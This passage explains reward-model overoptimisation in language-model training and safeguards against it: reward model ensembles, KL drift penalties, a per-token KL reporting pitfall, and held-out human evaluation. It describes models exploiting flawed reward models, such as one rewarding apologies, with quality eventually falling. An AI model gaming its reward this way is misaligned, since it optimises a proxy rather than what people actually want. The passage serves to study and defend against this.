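New labels are expensive, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep a reward model up to date. In one of its examples, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The method adjusts the reward model during training, using the internal activations of the model that writes the answers. These activations may show that the answers have changed, but finding out whether people like the new answers still requires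 asking them.

Developers can also use several reward models, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends. If three models give an answer 9, 8 and 2, the average is 6.3, but a cautious developer can use the lowest score, 2, as the reward. A bad answer then earns a high reward only if all three models overrate it. This helps only when the models make different mistakes, and models' errors in marking university essays overlapped heavily. According to the title of a study that Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

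Another common safeguard limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. Wolf and colleagues give the usual formula:

reward = judge's score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability originally)

With the penalty's weight β at 0.1, an answer that training has made 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited the damage, but at any given distance from the original model, the answers were no better than without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The rule from Aouad and colleagues suggests that the limit on drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

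A limit on drift can also be too loose to help. In *Better Call Reward*, the legal model's accuracy had dropped to 33% when the recorded KL divergence was about 0.007. Training software often reports an average per token. If 0.007 is such an average, the total for a 400-token answer would be nearly 3, which is more than the divergence produced by choosing the best of 16 answers. A developer who compared 0.007 with a limit meant for whole answers would have seen no problem.

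None of these safeguards shows whether people prefer the trained model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore advises testing the finished system on human judgements not used in training and on requests designed to make it fail. With 200 independent comparisons between the old and new models, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, small enough to detect a clear improvement or a serious decline.

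Those judgements have to stay out of every decision during training. If a developer trains 16 versions and releases the one that people liked best, the human judgements have been used for best-of-16 selection, and the winner's result will probably be too favourable. A fresh group of people would have to compare the chosen version with the original. Most of the experiments on overoptimisation used a large reward model in place of people, so they show that quality eventually falls but not how soon human readers would notice.
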